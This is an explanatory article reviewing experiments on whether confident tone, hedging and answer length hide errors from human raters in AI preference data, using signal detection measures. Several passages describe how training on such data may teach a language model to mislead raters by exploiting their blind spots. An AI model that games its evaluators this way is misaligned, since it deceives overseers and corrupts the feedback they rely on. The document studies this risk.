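# How the style of AI answers affects raters' ability to spot errors in preference data

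## What does it mean for a writing style to hide errors from raters?

Developers train AI chat models partly on human opinion. People called raters read two answers to the same question and choose the one they think is better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. This works well only if raters usually notice when an answer is wrong. Researchers suspect that the style of an answer (its tone, length, layout and vocabulary) affects how often raters notice mistakes, and that training may therefore favour styles that make mistakes hard to see.

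Take one small mistake. Julia Morgan designed Hearst Castle in California. Suppose a model names the wrong architect, in one of two ways:

- "Hearst Castle may perhaps be the work of Giancarlo Fabbroni, an Italian immigrant, though I could be wrong."
- "Hearst Castle is without doubt the work of Giancarlo Fabbroni, an Italian immigrant."

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had a chatbot invent Fabbroni for a quiz experiment in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*. The wording around him follows the word lists in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which used hedges such as "may" and "perhaps" to make a text sound less certain and boosters such as "definitely" and "without doubt" to make it sound more certain.

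Suppose two answers name the wrong architect for a building, one adding "I could be wrong" and the other "without doubt". A rater who knows who designed the building will flag both, and should arguably mark the confident one lower because it commits to the falsehood. Most raters don't know, and although they have a few minutes to look it up, they have to decide whether to bother. If they search when they read "I could be wrong" but not when they read "without doubt", they will catch the error in the hedged answer and miss it in the confident one.

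### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Records of such choices make up preference data. A rater may rank two answers or score each one, but either way the developer gets the rater's judgment and not the reason for it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) objected in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a single score hides any trade-offs the rater made. A win for the confident Fabbroni answer looks the same in the data whether the rater checked the name, guessed, or liked the prose.

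Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these records to train language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which developers collect human evaluations of a set of outputs, train a reward model to imitate those evaluations, and then optimise the language model to score well with the reward model. Developers use a reward model because people are too slow and expensive to judge every output generated during training. Given a question and an answer, the reward model returns a number that predicts how highly raters would score the answer. Its training data records which answers raters preferred, but not which answers were true.

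### Taste, criterion and sensitivity

If a rater compares the confident Fabbroni answer with a hedged answer that correctly names Morgan, and picks the Fabbroni answer, there are at least three possible explanations.

Raters may simply like confident writing, and this taste can decide their choice even when they have spotted a mistake, if the mistake seems minor compared with the pleasure of a clear answer. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark specific errors in 900 outputs and a separate group rate the same outputs for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them far less. The second group may have seen the factual errors and not minded much, or they may never have seen them, since nobody had asked them to look.

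A confident tone may also change a rater's criterion, which is how much doubt the rater needs before flagging an error. Such a rater has the same slight doubt about Fabbroni in either version but doesn't flag it when the tone is confident. The rater is also less likely to flag correct answers by mistake when they sound confident.

The confident tone may instead make the rater less able to tell flawed answers from sound ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. The rater may stop checking, so that an answer naming the wrong architect seems as plausible as one naming the right architect.

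The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Asking raters a separate question about accuracy may be enough to deal with taste, although it doesn't fully separate the two. In the same experiments, answers that belonged to a different question also got worse marks for factuality, which should not have depended on the question. The other two effects, a shifted criterion and lost sensitivity, also need different remedies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) notes that quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has moved, and that remedies for a moved criterion would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the general rule that changing what an observer gains or loses by each response moves the criterion, while degrading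 the evidence lowers sensitivity. A developer could then hope to correct a shifted criterion by paying raters for the errors they find. Lost sensitivity would require improving the evidence, for example by giving raters more time or better sources.

### Measuring detection

Signal detection theory separates criterion from sensitivity using two rates. Measuring these rates requires answers whose correctness the experimenter already knows, often because the experimenter planted the errors. The hit rate $H$ is the share of flawed answers that raters flag, and each flawed answer they pass is a miss. The false alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound answers that they wrongly flag.

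In this picture every answer gives the rater some amount of suspicion. Flawed answers give more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors read smoothly and some truths sound odd. The rater flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov give the formulas for sensitivity, written $d'$, and for the criterion $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function $z$ takes a share and returns the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area is left of the middle, so $z(0.50) = 0$, while $z(0.80)$ is about 0.84 and $z(0.20)$ about −0.84. This makes $d'$ the distance between the average suspicion that flawed answers cause and the average that sound ones cause. A $d'$ of 0 means the rater cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones. The criterion $c$ is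 how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages, and a higher value means the rater flags fewer answers, both flawed and sound.

Park and colleagues showed each of 800 people one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a planted contradiction, 39.4% of those with a missing step and 15.5% of the clean ones. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for missing steps.

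In a hypothetical example, raters judge 100 flawed and 100 sound answers written in a hedged tone, and flag 80 of the flawed ones and 20 of the sound ones. When the same claims appear in a confident tone, they flag only 60 of the flawed ones. Whether the raters have become less able to spot errors depends on how many of the sound answers they now flag.

| Tone and what changed | Flawed answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
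|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Confident, criterion rises | 60 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Confident, sensitivity falls | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 | 0 |

If false alarms drop from 20 to 8, the raters separate good answers from bad as well as before but have become reluctant to flag. If false alarms climb to 40, they flag as readily as before but often flag the wrong answers. The hit rate is 60% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A drop in overall accuracy isn't enough to distinguish them either, since accuracy falls from 80% to 76% in the first case and to 60% in the second. If false alarms stay at 20, the formulas give a $d'$ of 1.1 and a $c$ of 0.3, so both have changed even though the number of false alarms has not.

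An experiment that plants errors in every answer therefore cannot distinguish between the two effects. It also favours raters who are quick to flag statements as wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same formulas to people checking AI-assisted work, warns that counting only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion", and recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

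These measures have limits. A higher $c$ does not prove that raters became less willing to flag errors. The numbers would be the same if a confident tone made flawed and sound answers seem less suspicious by the same amount and raters kept their old threshold. Treating $d'$ as a measure of sensitivity alone also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for flawed and sound answers. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no flags cannot test this assumption, though graded confidence ratings can. Finally, $z$ is infinite for a rate of 0 or 1, which happens often when each rater sees only a few errors. A common correction is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total number of answers before computing the rates.

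Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, especially the phrase "false positive". Wen and colleagues use it for a wrong output that a human approves, which is a miss when the task is to detect errors. Park and colleagues use it for a flag on an error-free explanation, which is a false alarm. Pak and colleagues count accepting a correct answer as a hit, so their "false alarm" means accepting an invented answer, which is also a miss in error detection.

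The rates that Pak and colleagues reported also need converting. In their quiz, a simulated chatbot answered 30 questions in either a neutral or a polite tone, and 9 of its answers were false. The reported false alarm rates, 0.25 for neutral and 0.20 for polite, appear to be shares of all 30 questions. If so, participants accepted about 83% of the false answers in the neutral tone and 67% in the polite one. By the same conversion, they accepted about 91% and 89% of the correct answers. Pak and colleagues concluded that politeness made people more cautious and modestly more sensitive. The gain in sensitivity looks larger on the converted averages, with $d'$ rising from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. This is a rough calculation from group means, but it is consistent with their conclusion that a change of tone can affect both caution and sensitivity.

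Few studies separate sensitivity from response bias. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies on how people handle wrong or risky AI output, and it lists those two outcomes only for the politeness experiment. Most of the others measured reliance, meaning whether people went along with the AI, which depends on both sensitivity and response bias, and often on taste as well.

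### The claims to test

The worry about style in preference data is that it changes how many errors raters detect, that this change enters the preference data, and that training amplifies it. Hosking and colleagues proposed an early version of this in 2023. They considered their evidence on tone significant but called their evidence on training preliminary. Wen and colleagues later hypothesised that the reward model inherits the weaknesses of the raters it imitates, and that a language model optimised against it may learn to exploit them.

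Any one of these links could fail even if the others held. Experiments that vary tone can test the claim about detection directly, but only if the factual content stays fixed. It may not, because a model told to sound cautious tends to write less and refuse more, and a shorter answer has fewer places for errors.

Raters' leniency towards errors does not always distort preference data. Choosing between two answers involves no threshold for flagging errors, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain for choice tasks in general. If raters are equally lenient towards both answers, the leniency cancels out. It biases the choice when the answers differ in style and raters give only the confident one the benefit of the doubt. A loss of sensitivity does harm even when the styles match, because raters then pick the flawed answer more often by chance.

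Amplification also requires raters' mistakes to go with a recognisable style. More data can average out much of the noise that random mistakes add to a reward model, but it does not average out mistakes linked to a style, and a language model can change its style more easily than it can learn a fact such as who designed Hearst Castle.

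## Does a confident or hedged tone change how many errors raters report?

People reported fewer errors in confident-sounding text in the two experiments that tested this most directly. Hosking and colleagues had language models write in different tones, then compared the errors they found in the text with those crowdworkers reported. Park and colleagues later changed only a few words in each text, keeping the claims the same, and found a smaller effect in the same direction. It is less clear whether a confident tone makes people worse at telling text with errors from text without them, or only less willing to flag anything.

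### Telling models to sound sure or unsure

Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions from specifications, and answer how-to questions. They added a short instruction, hidden from the raters, to most of the prompts. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple language, as if for a child, and a fourth for complex language with long words and technical terms. Including a baseline with no added instruction, this gave 1,500 outputs.

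Three separate groups of workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, judged the outputs. One group gave each output an overall score. Another marked which of seven kinds of error it contained, including factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and repetition. The third rated how assertive and how complex the writing was. Their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although they also found simple language less assertive.

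The instructions for marking errors asked workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they can't have checked many. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of outputs and a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read the prompt (sometimes a whole news article) and both outputs, and answer seven questions about each one.

The added instructions might have changed the number of real errors, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves. They treated their labels as expert labels but acknowledged that these were not strictly unbiased. The table leaves out outputs in which the model refused the task.

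| Added instruction | Workers flagged a factual error | Experts found a factual error | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

As the tone became more assertive, the workers reported fewer factual errors, while the experts found more. The last column divides the workers' rate by the experts' rate to give the largest share of outputs with errors that the workers could have caught. With no added instruction, workers flagged 4.3% of outputs and experts found errors in 20.3%, so the workers caught at most about 21% of the outputs with errors. The true share is lower if they flagged any outputs that had no factual error.

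The ceilings are rough because the expert rates rest on small samples. The percentages are consistent with 6 flawed outputs out of 48 for the cautious tone, 12 out of 59 for the baseline and 14 out of 57 for the assertive tone. Differences of that size could easily arise by chance. But if the true error rate were about 20% for all three tones, the ceilings would still fall from 36% for the cautious tone to 22% for the baseline and 11% for the assertive tone, so the pattern doesn't depend on assertive outputs containing more errors.

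A single worker may also spot more errors than the 9% ceiling suggests. In an earlier experiment with a similar method, four workers judged each output, and Hosking and colleagues counted an error only if most of them marked it, with a tie counting as half. If they used the same rule here, and the workers judged independently, group hit rates of 57%, 21% and 9% correspond to about 55%, 30% and 18% for each worker. The gap between tones is smaller for individuals but still large.

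A more serious problem is that the instructions changed the content of the outputs as well as their tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Even without the refusals, cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, a model called Command 52B gave a recipe under the assertive instruction, but under the cautious one it wrote a few sentences about ordinary gin and suggested trying a recipe website. A worker who judges these two outputs has different claims to check in each. A short answer with few claims is also quicker to check, so workers may have caught more of its errors for that reason rather than because it sounded unsure.

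The pattern was similar for errors that workers could find without looking anything up. Checking whether an output is inconsistent with the request only requires comparing it with the prompt, yet workers caught at most 58% of these errors in the cautious tone, 33% in the baseline and 13% in the assertive tone. Workers also marked only 1.2% of assertive outputs as repetitive, while experts marked 10.5% of the ones they checked. These results make it less likely that a confident tone reduces error reports only by discouraging people from searching the web. The samples are again small, though, and the experts' 10.5% is just 6 outputs. Tone had no significant effect on how often workers reported self-contradiction, irrelevance or bad formatting.

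Complex language did not have the same effect as an assertive tone on how often workers reported factual errors, although Hosking and colleagues expected it to, because it might make the writer seem intelligent and knowledgeable. Workers flagged factual errors in 5.1% of the outputs in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, while experts found them in 25.0% and 18.6%. Workers therefore flagged at most 20% and 24% of the outputs in which experts found errors, close to the baseline figure. This suggests that not every stylistic sign of expertise affected the workers equally.

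Even among outputs generated with no added instruction about tone, those that one group of workers rated as more assertive got fewer error flags from another group. This is weaker evidence that tone affects error reports, since outputs with fewer errors may also read as more assertive.

None of these rates separates raters' ability to spot errors (sensitivity) from their willingness to report them (criterion), because they include only the total number of flags, not how many were on outputs without errors.

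### Changing only a few words

Park and colleagues avoided the problem of changing content. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write step-by-step explanations of moral judgements about everyday situations, each presented with a picture and a short description. They checked the explanations by hand, then planted one of three kinds of error in some of them. They either removed a step the argument needed (an omission), reversed an earlier claim (a contradiction), or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description (a hallucination).

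GPT-4 then made each explanation sound hedged, neutral or confident by adding words that signal a level of certainty and leaving the rest unchanged. The three versions differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens (word fragments). This changes the text much less than telling a model to write "authoritatively", which affects every sentence it produces.

Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, extending about 6 points either side of each figure. However, the reduction for the confident tone was statistically significant in a regression that controlled for error type, verdict and scenario difficulty.

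Hedging itself may not have affected how many errors raters reported, since the order of hedged and neutral text changed between the two versions of the paper. Confident text had the lowest rate in both. The first version, from November 2025, gave separate rates for explanations with right and wrong verdicts. Averaging these gives 49% for hedged text, 50% for neutral and 42% for confident.

Tone had no detectable effect on how much readers agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. This is evidence against a large effect of readers' taste for confident explanations, but it doesn't rule out a small one. On flawed explanations, readers who flagged an error rated their agreement at 3.30 on a seven-point scale, against 4.08 for those who missed it. If confidence stops a tenth of readers from flagging an error, average agreement should rise by less than 0.1 points. The experiment was too small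 to detect such a change, because the intervals around the agreement scores are about 0.2 points either side.

The drop in error reports was largest for omissions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these are also the most debatable errors, because a reader may consider the missing step too obvious to mention and supply it without noticing. If a confident tone encourages people to read an argument charitably, they would report fewer omissions even when they fully understood the argument.

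### Did readers see fewer errors or just flag less?

The overall rates for each tone can't be used to tell whether tone changes how many errors readers report, because they appear to include explanations with no planted error. Readers flagged about 58% of flawed explanations on average, higher than the rate for any of the three tones. Including the clean explanations, of which they flagged 15.5%, lowers the average to about 47%, in line with the tone figures. Some of the drop under a confident tone could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

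Suppose that readers of hedged text flagged 15.5% of clean explanations. To give the reported average, they must have flagged about 62% of the flawed ones, for a $d'$ of 1.3. There are then at least two ways for the average to fall to 40.5% with a confident tone:

- False alarms stay at 15.5% and hits fall to 49%. Sensitivity drops from 1.3 to 1.0, and the criterion rises a little too.
- False alarms fall to about 10% and hits fall to 51%. Sensitivity stays at 1.3 and only the criterion changes.

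Lost sensitivity and a shifted criterion are very hard to tell apart here. About 200 people saw a clean explanation, or some 67 for each tone if the split was even. In a group of that size, a false alarm rate of 15.5% is about ten people and a rate of 10% is six or seven. Chance alone could account for a difference of roughly four people, so even a full breakdown by tone would probably not distinguish the two.

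The regression provides weak evidence that a confident tone reduced false alarms. A confident tone lowered the log-odds of a flag by 0.49, reducing the odds by about 39%. The model used clean explanations in a neutral tone as the reference and allowed the effect of tone to vary by error type. With the usual coding for such a model, the coefficient for confident tone measures its effect on clean explanations. If that is the case here, readers became less willing to flag sound reasoning, which fits a shift in criterion. But Park and colleagues call the figure a main effect, meaning an average over all the explanations, so they may have coded the model differently.

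The same experiment contains a clear case in which counting the errors that people catch gives the wrong impression. Half of the explanations ended in a verdict that matched the majority view in the source dataset and half in the opposite verdict. Park and colleagues report the flags for each half, from which one can calculate sensitivity and criterion:

| Planted error | Verdict | Flawed flagged | Clean flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
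|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Right | 55% | 4% | 1.88 | 0.81 |
| Contradiction | Wrong | 82% | 27% | 1.53 | −0.15 |
| Omission | Right | 31% | 4% | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Omission | Wrong | 48% | 27% | 0.56 | 0.33 |

People report mistakes more readily when the verdict is wrong. They catch 82% of planted contradictions instead of 55%, but they also flag 27% of explanations that have no mistakes, instead of 4%. The criterion falls by almost a full unit, far more than chance would produce with about 100 people in each group. Sensitivity also falls, by an amount within the range of chance for contradictions but probably beyond it for omissions. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence that the reasoning contained an error.

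A hedged tone could have the same kind of effect. A phrase such as "it may perhaps be" might lead readers to report errors without helping them find any. Pak and colleagues' experiment on polite chatbots suggests otherwise, since it found a modest gain in sensitivity along with the extra caution. But politeness is not the same as hedging, and the participants in that quiz knew or could guess some of the answers.

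### Hedges when people can look things up

Raters in the experiments above had little time or little to check against. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let 404 participants use any source they liked to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people would not know the answer to. Some participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot with minor changes, and four of the eight were wrong.

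One group saw only unhedged answers. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). Everything after the opening phrase was the same. The hedged answers were chosen at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was correct.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
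|---|---|---|
| Unhedged answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy by statistically significant amounts. General hedges had effects in the same direction, but they were not significant. People with no AI did at least as well as any group that had it, so the gain mostly undid harm that the AI's answers had caused.

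In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute the gain from random hedges to people accepting fewer wrong answers. Part of this could be a shift in criterion, meaning that people became less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. People who trust a source too much can become more accurate just by trusting it less, particularly when the source is wrong half the time.

But a shift in criterion may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. Agreement fell by about 6 points, so if participants had only become more suspicious, accuracy could have risen by at most about 6 points, and only if every extra disagreement was with a wrong answer. Accuracy rose by about 9 points. This suggests that participants also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although these figures are estimates from a statistical model with wide margins of error and may not fit this arithmetic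 exactly.

The likely reason is that people who doubted an answer could look it up. Among participants who saw first-person hedges, 34% reported basing their response to a hedged answer partly on their own internet search, compared with 23% for an unhedged answer. Thirteen participants from the two hedging groups wrote that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to search. But another wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

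The benefit extended to answers without a hedge. Participants in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of questions where the AI hedged and 73.6% where it did not, a difference well within chance. People who never saw a hedge were right on 63.9%. Seeing the AI express doubt on some questions may have made people more careful on all of them. If so, an experiment that shows the same rater both hedged and confident answers will understate the effect of tone, because the hedges also change how the rater treats the confident answers.

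These accuracy figures may not apply directly to preference data. Participants had to answer a question themselves, which gives people more reason to search than scoring someone else's answer does. They were also an unusually careful group, since Kim and colleagues recruited workers with a special qualification for past performance and then discarded 38% of the completed responses for failing quality checks. And if an AI is right 95% of the time, raters with the same extra suspicion would mostly be doubting correct answers.

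### Hedges in the right and wrong places

Random hedges are useful in an experiment, but a developer would want a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared correctly placed hedges with those a real model's uncertainty would produce.

Poelitz and colleagues used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it out from 24 similar pieces and places its choice. The person cannot see which piece the model chose. They had 210 people read these exchanges from that person's point of view and say whether they would accept each move or step in, for example by undoing it or asking for an explanation. Everyone saw the same moves, and only 36% of them were correct.

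Four groups of about 42 people saw different messages from the AI. One group saw the original message, which often described the chosen piece only vaguely and sometimes just repeated the person's own ambiguous description. Another saw the same message with a precise description of the chosen piece. In the two remaining groups, the message had this description and also a hedge on some moves. For one of them, Poelitz and colleagues put the hedges only on wrong moves, covering about half of those. For the other, they hedged whenever the model's own reported uncertainty was above a threshold. Counting every move that people did not accept as a flag gives these approximate values:

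| Message | Wrong moves flagged | Right moves flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 21% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| With description | 43% | 21% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 64% | 26% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Description, hedges from model's uncertainty | 50% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all, and they rated the AI as very confident, at 85.5 out of 100. The description gave them something specific to check, and they flagged wrong moves twice as often with no increase in false alarms. The AI sounded just as confident as before, with a rating of 85.7.

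The two kinds of hedge made people equally suspicious, with a criterion of about 0.1 for both. Hedges on wrong moves raised sensitivity from 0.6 to 1.0, but hedges based on the model's own uncertainty lowered it to 0.3, because people flagged nearly twice as many correct moves as they did with the description alone. The model's reported uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance on the moves in this study, so these hedges were close to random. The comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but it suggests that hedging can make errors harder to spot.

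The experimenters knew which moves were wrong, and the well-placed hedges gave participants some of that information. A participant could do well by flagging every hedged move without reading the description, so the gain from these hedges doesn't show that people looked harder at the moves. In Park and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, tone was unrelated to whether an explanation was flawed, so any change in sensitivity would have had to come from how people read the text.

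Random hedges seem to have helped people answering medical questions and harmed people judging puzzle moves. Poelitz and colleagues say the medical experiment found that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true when comparing hedged with unhedged answers, but when comparing groups, first-person hedges did improve accuracy. The medical and puzzle results more plausibly differ because the medical participants could resolve a doubt by searching, whereas people reading about the puzzle couldn't see the board. Poelitz and colleagues showed the board to a fifth group, with the original unhedged message. This group flagged 70% of wrong moves and 35% of right ones, separating them about as well as people given well-placed hedges. Nobody combined the visible board with random hedges, which would test the explanation directly.

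More detail about a model's uncertainty does not necessarily help people detect errors. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that showed uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations between parts of the answer, or for the answer as a whole. The token display made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. With the relation display, people clicked links or searched the web less often, apparently because they relied on the uncertainty information instead of checking for themselves. The study shows that expressing uncertainty can reduce checking, but it is only indirect evidence about tone because it added displays rather than changing the wording of the answers.

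If a model sounds sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong, a rater with only three minutes can reasonably trust the confident answers and check the unsure ones. But models often don't hedge this way, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes their failure to express uncertainty properly as systematic. In the puzzle study, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of the instructions it received, although 47% of its placements were wrong.

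## Do length, formatting and polish hide errors too?

People are more inclined to accept an answer when its explanation is longer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Length seems to raise their threshold for calling an answer wrong, but there is little evidence that it makes them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. There is less evidence on other features. Crowd workers penalise clumsy English about as heavily as serious factual errors, and answers with irrelevant citations tend to win more votes, but neither finding shows that good English or citations cause people to miss errors. No experiment appears to have measured how headings and bullet points affect error detection.

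### Long answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared factual errors with brevity and bad English. They took 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. An answer could be correct, or contain one minor factual error, about three minor ones or about three major ones. It could also have no factual errors but contain the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each of these six kinds had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50. Wu and Aji reviewed all the answers by hand and edited those where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

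The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones should have been easier to notice. For example, one answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 paid workers compared the answers in pairs, choosing the better one or calling a tie. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts, although the questions were general. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. Every kind of answer starts at 1000, and a 100-point lead predicts a win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

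| Kind of answer | Crowd, long | Crowd, short | Experts, long | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

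Halving an answer's length lowered its crowd rating by 93 points on average, while several major errors lowered it by 66 points for long answers and 33 for short ones. The ratings predict that crowd workers would choose a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, and that experts would do so 31% of the time.

These numbers measure a preference. If length also hid errors, people should have been worse at picking a correct answer over a flawed one when both were long. The ratings predict that the crowd would pick a correct answer over one with several major errors 59% of the time when both were long and 55% when both were short. For the experts, the predicted rates are 83% and 76%. Neither group did worse on the long answers, even though the short ones had about the same number of errors in half the space. But the crowd was already close to chance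 on the short answers, so extra length could hardly have made it do worse.

### Judging accuracy on its own

Perhaps the workers saw the errors but still preferred the long answers for their extra detail. To address such trade-offs, Wu and Aji had people judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, and computed an Elo rating for each. A taste for detail should matter less when people are judging only accuracy.

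The crowd still barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. They rated short answers with several major errors 955 for accuracy and short correct answers 963, a gap that implies they would pick the correct answer 51% of the time. The experts' ratings were 787 and 1040, which imply 81%. Length also still influenced the crowd, who rated long correct answers 1056 for accuracy, 93 points above short correct ones. Since the twelve ratings average 1000, long answers with several major errors must have got about 1030. The crowd therefore tended to judge these answers more accurate than short correct ones.

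This makes it unlikely that taste alone explains the crowd's choices. Some taste may still have influenced the accuracy ratings, because the workers judged all three qualities together. Workers may also have been careless. The site let them submit a judgement after 20 seconds, too little time for most people to read two 100-word answers. In the first round, their choices agreed with the experts' only slightly more often than expected by chance.

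Separate ratings helped GPT-4, which also served as a judge, much more. Its overall ratings put long answers with several minor errors (1206) above short correct ones (1096), but its accuracy ratings put them well below (993 against 1158). GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors but gave length more weight in its overall ratings. Separate ratings can correct that weighting, but they can't help a rater who never noticed the errors.

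### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely an AI's answer was to be right, rather than which answer they preferred. In one experiment, 179 people each judged answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or short trivia questions. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others with a short one of 24 to 34 words. The rest had no explanation, just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Steyvers and colleagues also varied that opening sentence to make the model sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

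Longer explanations made people more confident. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they did not, and the ratio was more than 100 when short explanations were compared with none. But the extra text did not help people judge which answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which correspond to a $d'$ of about 0.14 and 0.25 under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory. The data were moderate evidence that long explanations made no difference to this measure.

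People therefore became more confident in both right and wrong answers, as they would with a higher criterion. But like Wu and Aji's crowd, they had little sensitivity to begin with, so it couldn't fall much. Most of them didn't know the subjects, and Steyvers and colleagues told the trivia group not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, participants who had seen the model's answer got 51% right, and the model got 52%.

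Matching the opening sentence to the model's confidence was more useful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgements where the confidence expressed in that sentence, whether high or low, matched the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. People then separated right from wrong answers better than they did with the models' default explanations. These internal probabilities were fairly informative, scoring about 0.75 or higher on the same measure, whereas the uncertainty that GPT-4.1 reported in the puzzle study predicted errors no better than chance. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they rarely knew a better answer than the one they doubted.

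Right and wrong answers can also be compared directly in an experiment by some of the team behind the medical-question study. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half came with an explanation of up to 180 words, and half came with links to three sources. Counting each disagreement with Theta as a flag gives these values:

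| What came with the answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The negative values of $d'$ arise because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often sounded more plausible than the right one.

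Adding an explanation raised the criterion by about 0.25, both with and without sources. It had no consistent effect on $d'$, which rose slightly without sources and fell slightly with them, and both changes could be due to chance. The share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 21.8% to 17.2%, but the share of right answers they objected to fell even more, from 32.8% to 21.8%. The drop in wrong answers caught therefore doesn't by itself show that explanations hide errors.

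A longer answer also gives the reader more material to check. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Across answers with and without sources, people rejected only 30% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent explanations and about 27% of those with none. Contradictions thus seem to do little more than cancel the extra acceptance that an explanation brings.

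In preference data, a greater reluctance to reject long answers would favour whichever of two answers is longer.

### Polished writing

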